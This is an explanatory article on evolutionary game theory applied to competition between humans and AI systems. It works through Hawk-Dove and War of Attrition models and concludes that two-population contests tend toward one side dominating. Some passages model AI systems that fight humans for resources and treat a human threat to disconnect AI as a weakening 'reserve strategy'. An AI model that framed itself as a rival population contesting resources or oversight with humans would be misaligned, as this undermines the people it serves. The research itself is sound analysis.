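# Evolutionary game theory and competition between humans and AI: which strategies could be evolutionarily stable

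## What evolutionary game theory is and how it came to be applied to humans and AI

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how ways of behaving spread through a population when the success of each depends on how common the others are. Biologists developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, largely to explain conflict between animals, and economists, anthropologists and philosophers later used it to study customs and norms. In the last few years, a small number of authors have applied it to people and AI systems. Some want to predict how the two will settle conflicts or share resources, and some want to predict whether one will displace the other. Their predictions come from a few models, most of them simple enough to work through by hand. How far to trust the predictions depends largely on assumptions taken from biology.

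### Games and rational players

In game theory, a game is any situation in which what one party gets depends partly on what the others do. A strategy is a rule for what an individual does, such as "fight" or "cooperate until the other defects". The payoff is what the individual gains or loses. A player may also randomise, for instance by fighting on 40% of occasions. This is called a mixed strategy, and the options it draws on are called pure strategies.

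The central concept is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. If everyone drives on the left, nobody gains by switching to the right, so everyone driving on the left is a Nash equilibrium. Everyone driving on the right is also one, and the concept gives no reason to expect one over the other.

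The traditional explanation for why players reach an equilibrium is that they reason their way to it. In *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, a 1997 interview published by Web of Stories, the British biologist John Maynard Smith describes classical game theory as the study of what a reasonable man would do against an opponent he takes to be equally reasonable. This requires players to have consistent preferences over every possible gamble on the outcomes, which real people often lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) mentions experiments in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

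### Natural selection in place of reason

Evolutionary game theory does not require animals to be intelligent. Maynard Smith remarks in the same interview that an animal is "probably as thick as two planks", and Maynard Smith (1989), looking back on the idea in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, wrote that "natural selection replaces reason". The theory requires only that behaviour affects the number of offspring and that offspring tend to behave like their parents. Strategies with high payoffs then become more common without anyone having chosen them.

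An early forerunner of the idea was the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of why males and females are about equally common even in species where most males never mate. Members of the scarcer sex leave more descendants on average, so parents who produce more of that sex have more grandchildren, and the ratio moves back toward one to one. Richard Lewontin made the first explicit use of game theory in evolutionary biology in 1961. The work that founded the field began with a manuscript about antlers that the American polymath George Price sent to *Nature* in August 1968. *Birth of the first ESS*, a history of the episode, reports that Maynard Smith refereed it. Maynard Smith later worked out the formal condition for stability, looked for Price's paper so he could cite it, found that it had never been published, and tracked Price down in London.

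In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), Maynard Smith and Price set out to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer crash antlers furiously but hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. Biologists usually explained such restraint as good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price objected that selection between groups works only in rather special circumstances, so restraint must also benefit the individual that shows it.

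They tested this with a computer simulation of five strategies. A contestant gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury, with small adjustments for scratches and time saved. "Hawk" always fights dangerously, while "Mouse" never does and flees from any opponent that does. "Retaliator" fights by the conventions but answers a dangerous attack in kind. "Bully" attacks but backs down if the opponent hits back. "Prober-Retaliator" behaves like Retaliator but occasionally attacks, and continues if it meets no resistance. In a population almost entirely of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points per contest and a Mouse +19.5, so Hawks would become less common. Retaliators averaged 29.0 against one another, and no other strategy did better against them.

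Maynard Smith and Price noted that Hawk would become stable if a single dangerous move injured the opponent with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1, because striking first would then be an advantage. The same would happen if retreating were as harmful as being injured, as it might be for an animal that fights only one battle in its life.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

The lasting contribution of the paper was a definition. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it, where invasion means the growth of an initially rare strategy. To make this exact, write E(A, B) for the payoff to a user of strategy A who meets a user of strategy B. Then S is an ESS if, for every alternative M:

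1. E(S, S) ≥ E(M, S); and
2. if E(S, S) = E(M, S), then E(S, M) > E(M, M).

While M is rare, nearly every opponent uses S, so M's success depends first on whether it does as well against S as S does against itself. If M does worse, it dwindles. If it does equally well, selection does not reduce its numbers, and they may rise by chance until users of M begin to meet one another. Condition 2 requires that S then does better against M than M does against itself.

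Condition 1 alone requires S to be a best reply to itself, which is the Nash condition for a game in which both players have the same options. Every ESS is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but not every Nash equilibrium is an ESS, because a Nash equilibrium permits ties. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two users of a new strategy get 2 each when they meet, while every other pairing yields 1 each. A population in which everyone uses the old strategy is at a Nash equilibrium, since a lone innovator still gets 1 and gains nothing by switching. But the population is not stable, because once there are two innovators, they can meet, earn 2 each, and start to spread.

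Ties of this kind can affect which strategy prevails. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS, but it narrowly fails their own definition. Mouse and Retaliator never start a dangerous fight, so when only these two are present they behave identically, and every pairing yields 29.0. Mouse can therefore become more common by chance, with no selection against it. According to their paper, once Mouse exceeds about 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliator, which exploits Mouse, replaces Retaliator as the most common type.

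Some games have no ESS. In rock-paper-scissors, the only candidate is playing each option a third of the time. A player who always chooses rock does as well against that strategy as the strategy does against itself, and the strategy does no better against rock than rock does against itself, so condition 2 fails. Games can also have more than one stable outcome. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) report in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* that Gale and Eaves found a second one, a mix of Hawks and Bullies, among the strategies of the 1973 paper. Which of the two a species reaches depends on how its ancestors behaved.

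Maynard Smith and Parker warn that one can show a strategy is an ESS only relative to a stated list of alternatives, so a new strategy reopens the question. Even a strategy that satisfies both conditions is guaranteed to resist only small invasions, and a rival that arrives in sufficient numbers may still displace it.

### The replicator equation

The ESS conditions describe where a population might stay put. They do not describe how it gets there. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied the missing motion. Suppose that users of strategy i leave copies at a rate fᵢ, which is the strategy's fitness and which the model sets equal to its payoff. The population as a whole then grows at the average rate f̄. If xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, a line of calculus gives

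dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

This is the replicator equation. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. The share changes faster when the gap is bigger and when there are already more users to copy. A strategy with no users stays at zero, however high its payoff would be, because the equation describes copying but not invention.

Taylor and Jonker thought a strategy could spread because individuals have offspring who behave as they do, or because individuals switch to strategies that are doing well. Later work showed that switching leads to the replicator equation if each person occasionally compares results with someone picked at random, and copies that person, if they are more successful, with a probability proportional to the difference. The same mathematics can therefore describe the spread of genes and fashions, which is a large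 part of why the theory came to be used outside biology.

Taylor and Jonker also proved that, apart from some degenerate cases, a population close to an ESS returns to it under this equation. The converse does not hold, as they showed with a three-strategy game in which the population spirals in to a resting point that is not an ESS. With only two strategies, the two notions of stability are equivalent, so two-strategy games are a convenient place to begin.

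### Hawks and doves

The best-known of these games, Hawk-Dove, has two strategies. Maynard Smith named it in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when hawks and doves were widely discussed. Maynard Smith and Parker set out the two-strategy version and its solution, though later accounts often credit it to the 1973 paper, which used the five strategies above.

Two individuals want the same prize, worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove makes a show of strength but retreats if the other attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of taking the prize or suffering an injury that costs C, so each expects (V − C)/2. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize, and two doves get V/2 each on average. With V = 4 and C = 10, the payoffs to the individual named on the left are:

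| | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

Neither pure strategy is stable, because a lone hawk among doves gets 4 while the doves get 2, and a lone dove among hawks gets 0 while the hawks get −3.

Now let p be the share of hawks, and suppose that everyone is equally likely to meet anyone else. This is a one-population model, in which all individuals draw on the same pool of strategies and can meet one another. A hawk's expected payoff is −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p, and a dove's is 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p. The two are equal when p = V/C = 0.4, where hawks and doves both average 1.2. This mix is an interior equilibrium, a resting point at which more than one strategy is present.

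A shift in either direction corrects itself. If the share of hawks rises to 50%, they fight each other more often. A hawk then averages 0.5 and a dove 1.0, so hawks decline. If the share falls to 30%, a hawk averages 1.9 and a dove 1.4, so hawks recover. Each strategy does better than the other when it is rare, which is enough to keep both in the population.

The formal definition gives the same answer. If every individual plays hawk with probability 0.4, every strategy earns exactly 1.2 against them, so condition 1 gives a tie and condition 2 applies. Against an invader who plays hawk with probability m, the resident earns 5(0.4 − m)² more than the invader earns against its own kind. This difference is positive for every m other than 0.4, so the mixed strategy is an ESS. The 40% can describe a population in which two-fifths always fight or one in which everybody fights two-fifths of the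 time, because the averages are the same in this simple model.

A stable mix of strategies is not necessarily the best one for the population. If everyone were a dove, each would average 2 instead of 1.2, because there would be no hawks to injure each other in fights. When the value of the prize outweighs the harm from injury, hawks do better whatever the others do, and they take over.

### Small populations

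The replicator equation treats the population as infinitely large, so luck averages out. In a finite population, luck can eliminate a good strategy or establish a bad one. The standard model for finite populations is the Moran process, which Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues extended to games in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (2004). At each step, one of N individuals leaves a copy, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces an individual picked at random. If no new variants appear, one strategy eventually takes over the whole population. The chance that a single newcomer's strategy does so is its fixation probability. This is 1/N for a newcomer with the same fitness as the rest, and (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/rᴺ) for one whose fitness is always r times that of the others. In a population of 100, a newcomer with a constant 10% advantage therefore has about a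 9% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a neutral one.

Population size can even reverse which strategy selection favours. In one game that Taylor and colleagues analyse, strategy A beats strategy B at every frequency in an infinite population, but selection favours B in populations of 21 or fewer. This happens because A earns little from meeting B while B earns a lot from meeting A, and in a small population, raising a rival's payoff puts a strategy at a disadvantage. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, by Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, proposes a test of stability for finite populations. A single newcomer with a different strategy must have lower fitness than the residents, and its probability of taking over a population of N individuals must be below 1/N. The classical ESS conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for passing this test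 in small populations, and are necessary but not sufficient in large ones. The difference matters when there are few competitors, as with the leading AI developers, who number in the dozens at most.

### What an application to humans and AI has to specify

The mathematics of evolutionary game theory does not depend on the individuals being animals. But to apply it to humans and AI, modelers have to specify who belongs to which population, what counts as fitness, and how strategies pass from one individual to another. Biology mostly settles these matters for animals, but modelers have to make these choices for AI, and the predictions depend on what they choose.

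If people and AI systems form one population, the Hawk-Dove result determines the share of hawks in the whole population, but not how many of them are people and how many are AI systems. With equal numbers of each, 40% hawks could mean that 80% of the AI systems fight and none of the people do, or the reverse. The alternative is a two-population model, in which members of one group meet members of the other and each group's strategies evolve separately. The choice of model affects which strategies are stable. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that the 40% strategy stops being stable once contestants can tell which of two roles they occupy and can act on it.

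Fitness was straightforward in 1973, when payoffs stood for contributions to reproductive success. For a human habit, it would have to be something like the rate at which other people take the habit up. For an AI system, it might be the number of copies in use or the chance that a developer builds the next version on it, and a system could do well on one measure but not the other. The replicator equation also rests on the assumption that the game is the only source of differences in fitness, which Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, consider badly neglected. Suppose that hawks leave one extra copy per unit of time whichever opponent they meet, perhaps because they take fewer resources to produce. In the example above, their fitness becomes 5 − 7p, and the equilibrium moves from 40% hawks to 60%. With three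 extra copies, the doves disappear. Tarnita and Traulsen, whose own model also tracks absolute numbers, show that such differences can turn any of the standard two-strategy outcomes into another. This seems a serious concern for AI systems, which can differ greatly in how much they cost to copy and run.

Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, list learning, copying, inheritance and even infection as ways a strategy may spread. The long-run outcome can depend on which of these operates. For example, some plausible learning rules let a strategy survive even though another is better in every situation, whereas under the replicator equation such a strategy dies out if all strategies are present at the start. Hofbauer and Sigmund also report that every reasonable adjustment process fails to reach a Nash equilibrium in at least some games.

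Evidence on how people change their strategies only partly supports the copying model. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, cite experiments in which imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices. They also cite recent experiments in which people often followed what others did rather than what others earned, whereas the usual derivation assumes that people copy success. Zheng and colleagues favour models in which individuals learn by trial and error from their own results.

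Researchers have applied evolutionary game theory to humans and AI for different purposes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between militaries will select for selfish AI agents. *Evolutionary Game Theory*, an appendix to the AI Safety Book textbook, covers the subject because evolutionary pressures may act on AI developers as well as on their systems. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) examines people's habits of handing work to AI and checking the results, and the collective patterns those habits could become locked into. Other modellers study hybrid populations, in which people revise their strategies while AI agents follow fixed rules, to find out whether a few such agents could make people more cooperative. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, make the most direct attempt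 to forecast relations between humans and AI, hoping to predict an eventual equilibrium between them from Hawk-Dove and two other classic games.

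## Stability when humans and AI systems are two separate populations

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof list thirteen models from evolutionary game theory and base their forecast on three of them: Hawk-Dove, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the War of Attrition, in which two contestants each wait for the other to give up. In the 2025 version, they say they chose these three because time was limited and the models are widely accepted and relevant. In the enlarged version of August 2026, they describe the three as archetypes of the theory that match basic types of interaction between humans and AI.

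They conclude from the Hawk-Dove game that humans and AI will probably reach a "dynamic balance" in which neither cooperation nor competition dominates. They conclude from the War of Attrition that competition for resources may lead to conventions for sharing, contests of some optimal length, or asymmetric equilibria.

The Hawk-Dove argument, which is made in words rather than with a formal model, is plausible as a description of politics but does not fit the game's payoffs. It holds that AI systems that pursue their objectives without restraint may provoke people into regulating or disconnecting them, whereas restraint on both sides would let the two develop together, so some balance between the extremes is likely. In Hawk-Dove, however, the best reply to a hawk is to back down rather than fight back, and mutual restraint is unstable because a lone hawk does better than the doves around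 it. A game in which aggression provokes aggression would need other payoffs or other strategies, such as the Retaliator strategy of 1973, and might have other equilibria.

### The 2026 simulation

The enlarged version adds SOHAI-Chess, a computer simulation set in health policy and regulation, in which one human agent plays against one AI agent representing ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The default values for the human agent's traits come from a review of eight papers on decision-making in health services. Rationality scores 0.88 because seven of the papers mention it, and compassion scores 0.25 because two do. The AI agent's values for cooperation, memory and tolerance of costs come from published studies, and its capability value comes from benchmark scores. Its values for learning and autonomy are assumptions based on the developers' published design principles. Users can change any of these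 settings. With the defaults, games between the human agent and Claude tend toward cooperation in all three models.

These results follow from the model's settings and provide little evidence about people or Claude. The number of papers that mention compassion does not measure how much compassion changes anyone's payoff in a conflict. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof also assume that the loss from escalation is larger when the AI is more capable, and they report that raising Claude's capability leads to more restraint. In Hawk-Dove, this result follows directly from the assumption, because the equilibrium share of hawks is V/C and a larger loss from escalation (C) lowers that share. The program computes its Hawk-Dove result from a formula for one human and one AI, so it does not test whether a rare strategy could invade. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof put less weight on any one forecast than on the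 range of fields where others could use the method.

### Hawk-Dove with two populations

Whether Hawk-Dove predicts a balance depends on who can copy whom. The equilibrium of 40% hawks came from a one-population model. A person can copy another person's way of dealing with AI, and a developer can copy one AI system's behaviour into another, but a person cannot become an AI system by imitation. Human strategies therefore compete with other human strategies, and AI strategies with other AI strategies, as in a two-population model. In the simplest version of that model, every contest is between a human and an AI system.

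Keep V = 4 and C = 10, and let x be the share of hawks among humans and y the share among AI systems. A human hawk meets an AI hawk with probability y, so it expects −3y + 4(1 − y) = 4 − 7y. A human dove expects 2(1 − y) = 2 − 2y. The hawk's advantage is the difference, 2 − 5y. Since a fraction x of humans are already hawks, a hawk's payoff exceeds the human average by (1 − x)(2 − 5y), and the replicator equation becomes

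dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 5y).

The same steps for the AI systems give

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 5x).

The human hawks' advantage no longer depends on x. In a single population, hawks do worse as they become more common because they run into one another. Here human hawks never meet other human hawks. When they become more common, AI hawks do worse and become rarer, which increases the human hawks' advantage.

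The equilibrium at x = y = 0.4 is unstable. Suppose chance moves the share of hawks to 45% among humans and 35% among AI systems. Human hawks now earn 1.55 and human doves 1.30, so the share of human hawks rises further. AI hawks earn 0.85 and AI doves 1.10, so the share of AI hawks falls further. More generally, let u and v be small deviations of x and y from 0.4. Close to the equilibrium, du/dt ≈ −1.2v and dv/dt ≈ −1.2u. The sum u + v therefore shrinks at a rate of 1.2, while the difference u − v grows at the same rate and doubles about every 0.58 units of time. This makes the equilibrium a saddle, a resting point that attracts in one direction and repels in another. The populations return to it only if their shares of hawks are exactly equal.

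There are four other resting points, one for each combination in which both sides are uniform:

| Humans | AI systems | Payoff to a human | Payoff to an AI system | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all hawks | all doves | 4 | 0 | yes |
| all doves | all hawks | 0 | 4 | yes |
| 40% hawks | 40% hawks | 1.2 | 1.2 | no |
| all doves | all doves | 2 | 2 | no |
| all hawks | all hawks | −3 | −3 | no |

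When all humans fight and all AI systems yield, a human who switched to dove would get 2 instead of 4, and an AI system that switched to hawk would get −3 instead of 0, so neither switch can spread. The reverse arrangement is stable for the same reason. Both arrangements are Nash equilibria in pure strategies. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that Hawk-Dove has none, which is true only if both players must do the same thing.) Both have a higher average payoff than the interior equilibrium because nobody gets hurt, but one side takes everything.

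When humans and AI systems meet only each other, the Hawk-Dove game predicts that one side will dominate, but not which one. If both sides adapt at the same speed, the side that starts with the larger share of hawks dominates.

A large enough difference in strength leaves only one stable outcome. If AI systems win a fraction w of fights, an AI hawk facing a human hawk has an expected payoff of 4w − 10(1 − w), which is positive once w exceeds 10/14, or about 71%. Above that threshold, AI systems do better to fight whatever people do, so people do better to yield. If AI systems win 60% of fights, both outcomes are still stable, including the one in which the stronger side always yields.

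### Why the balance fails

This result does not depend on the numbers chosen. Taylor (1979), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies with Two Types of Player*, extended the definition of an ESS to games between two types of player, such as two competing species or the two sexes. A state is an ESS if, whenever a few newcomers enter each population, the sum of the two newcomer groups' average fitnesses is less than the same sum for the residents. Taylor showed that, apart from degenerate cases, populations return to such a state under the two-population replicator equation.

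The 40% equilibrium fails this test. If newcomers make up a small fraction ε of each side, and play hawk with probability m among humans and n among AI systems, the residents' combined advantage over them is 10ε(m − 0.4)(n − 0.4). In the one-population game the corresponding expression was a square, 5(0.4 − m)², so the residents beat every invader. Here it is negative, and the newcomers do better overall, whenever one side's newcomers play hawk more than 40% of the time and the other side's less, because each deviation raises the other's payoff.

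Reinhard Selten proved a general theorem to this effect in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (Selten, 1978), a working paper that was published in a journal in 1980. The theorem covers contests in which the two contestants always occupy different roles, such as owner and intruder, and know which role they have. In these contests, a strategy is evolutionarily stable only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that anyone who deviates does worse. This rules out mixed strategies, because a player who randomises between two options must be doing equally well with both.

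Lecture notes by Geritz (2011) give a short proof that residents are not stable if a variant that behaves differently in only one role does just as well as they do. To be stable, the residents would have to do better against the variant than the variant does against itself. But a contestant in the changed role only meets opponents in the other role, where the variant behaves exactly as the residents do. The two payoffs are therefore equal, and the residents do not meet the condition. "Human" and "AI system" are roles in this sense if each contestant can tell which it is and never faces its own kind.

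A stable mix of strategies can survive within one population if its members affect one another's success. Taylor found this in a model of parents deserting their young. Males who desert must wait for another available female. That wait is shorter when more males stay with their broods, which makes desertion more rewarding. Some males can therefore desert while others stay, in stable proportions. In the simple Hawk-Dove contest between humans and AI systems, members of the same group don't affect one another's success, but they would if they also met each other in contests.

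### Contests of endurance

The War of Attrition leads to a similar split. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) introduced it as a model of animal displays in which the contestant that continues longer wins. Suppose the prize is worth 4 and waiting costs each contestant 1 per minute. If rivals give up at a rate of h per minute, waiting another short time dt costs dt and brings an expected gain of 4h·dt. These are equal when h = 1/4. In a single population, the equilibrium is for everyone to give up at random at that rate. The average contest then lasts two minutes, so each contestant's average cost is 2, which cancels the expected gain from winning 4 half the time.

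With two populations, this arrangement is fragile for the same reason as the 40% equilibrium. If AI systems become slightly more persistent, humans do better to leave at once, which in turn favours persistence among AI systems. At the resulting equilibrium, AI systems are prepared to wait more than four minutes and humans leave immediately, with payoffs of 4 and 0 again. The roles could also be reversed. Intermediate cases can also exist when contestants differ in how much they value the prize and know only their own valuation. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) describe an example with a continuous range of asymmetric equilibria.

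Doreswamy and Horstmanshof are therefore right that the War of Attrition can produce asymmetric equilibria. Their other two predictions have less support. The basic model has no optimal contest length, because the contest either lasts a random time or ends at once. The "convention" it produces is an agreement about who gets the whole prize, since the contestants never divide it.

Such a convention can also become unstable if the threat behind it weakens unnoticed. In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Parker and Rubenstein use "reserve strategy" to mean what a contestant does if it has to fight. "Fight in role A, retreat in role B" is an ESS only if the reserve strategy is damaging enough, but in a population that follows the convention, contestants normally never use it, so nothing keeps it from weakening. If the dominant side's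 willingness to wait falls from five minutes to three, a challenger that outlasts it loses 3 by waiting but gains a prize worth 4. A human threat to disconnect AI systems would be a reserve strategy of this kind if people never carried it out.

### Sides that always lose

The biologist Alan Grafen raised a stronger objection to one-sided conventions in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (1987), arguing that the payoffs change once a convention takes hold. The cost of losing a fight is how much worse the loser's future prospects are than if it had retreated. If animals can breed only on a territory, and territories last and are rarely vacant, an animal that always gives way to owners will probably never breed, so it has very little to lose even in a fatal fight. Grafen called this the desperado effect, and he called an asymmetry divisive if respecting it creates a class of permanent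 losers. Age is not divisive when the young give way to the old, because the young will be old one day and so have future prospects to lose.

In the Hawk-Dove example, the losing side keeps yielding only while its C is greater than V. If its C falls to 3, fighting earns (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5 and yielding still earns 0, so the losers start to fight. The other side, whose cost is still 10, now does better by yielding. If this reversal lasts, the new losers may also come to have little to lose by fighting.

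The difference between humans and AI systems looks like a divisive asymmetry, since an individual's type does not change with time. The objection is strongest when the contested resource is essential and the losers have no substitute for it. Grafen accepts that conventions can settle disputes that are minor or over things that soon become available again, such as the patches of sunlight that speckled wood butterflies occupy, which come and go within hours. A rule that people always yield to AI, or the reverse, is therefore easier to sustain for places in a queue for computing time than for the means of survival.

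A convention can also depend on who owns the resource rather than on which side a contestant belongs to. Maynard Smith and Parker studied a strategy they called Bourgeois, in which owners fight and intruders yield. If humans and AI systems both followed it, an owner who stopped fighting would get 2 instead of 4, and an intruder who started fighting would get −3 instead of 0. The convention is therefore a strict equilibrium of the game between the two groups. If each side owned the resource half the time, each would average 2, and neither would always lose. This outcome is closer than the interior equilibrium to the peaceful sharing that Doreswamy and Horstmanshof hope for. But the theory gives no reason to expect ownership to become the deciding cue, and the result would be far from equal if one side owned nearly everything at the start.

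### Experiments with people

*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) tested in the laboratory how play differs between one population and two. The experiment had eight sessions, seven with twelve students and one with ten. The students played Hawk-Dove continuously in two-minute periods and could switch strategy at any time. Two hawks earned nothing, two doves earned 9 each, and a hawk facing a dove earned 15 while the dove earned 3. With these payoffs, the interior equilibrium is two-thirds hawks. Each student played ten periods against everyone else in the session and another ten against only the members of the other half. Nobody told the students which arrangement was in force, and the screen looked the same in both.

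When everyone played everyone, the share of hawks reached two-thirds within seconds and stayed there. When each half of the students played only the other half, the halves diverged. By the end of a period, the share of hawks was 60 percentage points higher in the more hawkish half than in the other, compared with a gap of 23 points in the one-population periods, where chance alone would produce about 21. Total earnings rose from 55% to 77% of the maximum because there were fewer fights, but inequality also rose. The students in the losing half had good reason to resist an outcome that gave them 3 and their opponents 15, so the result is quite strong evidence that people following their own payoffs can produce a split that nobody planned.

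The split was incomplete. On average, one student in the hawkish half and one or two in the dovish half went against the pattern. Aggression jumped at the start of the two-group periods before subsiding, which Oprea and colleagues think may reflect brief vendettas. They also report that in an earlier experiment by Friedman, with 10 to 16 rounds of play, two groups came within one player of the predicted split in only 14% of cases and stayed within two players of the interior equilibrium in 81%. Groups may therefore spend a long time near a saddle before leaving it. Relations between humans and AI could look balanced for a while even if the balance were unstable, and the payoffs might change before it broke down.

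How people learn may also matter. In *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022) show that mixing can be stable under some plausible rules by which individuals revise their behaviour based on samples. In earlier theory, they note, two populations reach a one-sided equilibrium from almost any starting point. Neither experiment included AI systems, so how the AI side would adjust is an open question.

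### Meetings within each group

Humans also compete with humans, and AI systems with other AI systems. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, joined the one- and two-population models with a number κ, the weight of meetings with the other group. At κ = 0 everyone meets only their own kind, and at κ = 1 only the other kind. With V = 4 and C = 10, the human equation becomes

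dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 5[(1 − κ)x + κy]),

and the AI equation is the same with x and y exchanged. Near the 40% equilibrium, the sum of the two deviations still shrinks at a rate of 1.2. The difference now changes at a rate of −1.2(1 − 2κ). It shrinks if κ is below 1/2 and grows if κ is above 1/2. The interior equilibrium is therefore stable when more than half of all meetings are within the groups, because human hawks then run into each other often enough to hold their numbers down.

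The one-sided outcomes become stable only above κ = 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, one population is all doves and the other is a mix of hawks and doves. At κ = 0.55, for instance, 89% of the mixed population are hawks.

The rule also applies to groups that differ in how often their members meet the other side. The interior equilibrium is stable if the fraction of human meetings that are with AI systems, plus the fraction of AI meetings that are with humans, is less than one. If meetings are random, the two fractions add up to exactly one, whatever the sizes of the groups. This is the one-population case, which does not determine how the hawks are divided between humans and AI systems. For both sides to settle at 40% hawks, each has to meet its own kind more often than it would at random.

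The balanced outcome depends on Benndorf and colleagues' assumption that individuals behave the same way toward both groups, perhaps because they cannot tell who belongs to which or because adjusting is too much trouble. Someone who can tell a person from an AI system may fight one and yield to the other. In that case, experience within the group no longer restrains behaviour toward the other group, and the one-sided outcomes return. The balanced outcome is therefore more likely where AI agents are hard to distinguish from people, as in some online markets, than where everyone knows whom they are dealing with.

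Benndorf and colleagues tested the model with 144 participants in Düsseldorf, using the same payoffs as the Californian experiment. For these payoffs, the split should begin at κ = 1/2 and become complete above 2/3. In the last minute of play, the gap between the groups' shares of hawks was:

| κ | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 to 13 |
| 0.6 | 31, 37 and 65 in three sessions, about 15 in the other three |
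| 0.8 | 70 to 95 in five sessions, 45 in the sixth |
| 1 | 93 on average |

The change happens roughly where the theory predicts, but less sharply. At high κ, most departures from the prediction came from the losing group, where some members kept playing hawk, apparently hoping to reverse the roles. In some sessions at κ = 0.8, the groups switched roles several times. At low κ, there were fewer hawks than the theory predicts. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game*, found that a model in which people respond to payoffs with some random error predicts both kinds of deviation.

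### Households with and without AI agents

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) applies the two-population model to AI agents that act for people. In its game, two households each want to run an appliance at the same popular time. If both do so, the price of electricity rises and each bears a cost of 1. If one moves to another time, it bears a cost of 1 + p, where p is between 0 and 1 and represents inconvenience, and the other bears no cost. If both move, each bears a cost of 2 + p. In a single round, both households stay at the popular time, although their total cost would be lower if one moved.

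If the households deal with each other repeatedly, they can take turns. One starts at the popular time, the other starts by moving to another time, and afterwards each copies what the other did last. As in Hawk-Dove, this works only if the two sides begin differently. Perera and colleagues point out that a one-population model is therefore inadequate, so they use two populations.

They set p at 0.5 and ran 1,000 simulations from random starting points. When the chance δ of another round was 0.51, most runs ended with both sides always staying at the popular time. When it was 0.95, more runs ended in turn-taking. They then gave artificial agents an extra reward for cooperation that lowered costs for both sides. Populations of these agents reached turn-taking even at δ = 0.51.

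In a further test, only one population used these agents. Both populations did better than with no agents, but the one without them could gain more, because the agents were more likely to move first. In the model, if always staying at the popular time is a burden of 1, the household that moves first bears (1 + p)/(1 + δ), and the other bears δ times that amount. The first mover bears 0.99 and the other 0.51 at δ = 0.51, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 at δ = 0.95. When dealings are likely to be short, nearly all the benefit goes to the household without an agent.

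The model is small and has not been tested with real households. It does illustrate one difference between AI systems and animals, since designers can change what the AI side treats as its payoff. The extra reward did not change the possible pure equilibria, but it changed which of them the populations reached. So when a two-population game has several stable outcomes, which one the populations reach may depend on the objectives developers give their agents as well as on history.

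### How often stable balances occur

Hawk-Dove is only one game, and nobody knows the actual payoffs between humans and AI systems. In *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, Song, Duong and Han (2026) study games in general by drawing every payoff at random from a normal distribution. They give each of two populations two strategies, then calculate how often an interior equilibrium exists and how often populations that start near it converge to it. They also check their results on a million simulated games.

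| Who meets whom | Interior equilibrium exists | It exists and is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Only members of different groups | 25% | 0% |
| Only members of the same group | 25% | 6.25% |
| Both, with equal weight | 21.6% | 5.4% |

The zero arises for the same reason that the balance in Hawk-Dove fails. When groups meet only each other, a strategy's advantage does not depend on how common it is in its own group, so neither population corrects itself. The interior equilibrium is then either a saddle or a centre, a point that the populations circle without getting any closer. Centres arise when the two sides have opposing interests. For example, inspectors gain from checking when cheating is common, and cheats gain from cheating when checks are rare. A "dynamic balance" between humans and AI could be a permanent cycle of this kind, but only in a game other than Hawk-Dove.

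When both kinds of meeting occur, 34.6% of the random games have at least two stable outcomes, so the result often depends on the starting point. That share rises to 41.4% in games with three populations, which could represent AI developers, users and regulators. Only about 1% of these three-population games have a stable equilibrium in which all three populations keep both strategies.

These percentages do not estimate how likely humans and AI are to reach a balance, because real payoffs do not come from a normal distribution. They also depend on the method. When Song and colleagues drew the coefficients of the replicator equations at random instead of the payoffs, the share of games with an interior equilibrium fell from 21.6% to 8.3%. The 0% figure for groups that meet only each other is more robust, because it holds under the replicator equation for any payoffs.

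## Whether the side that adapts faster gains the advantage

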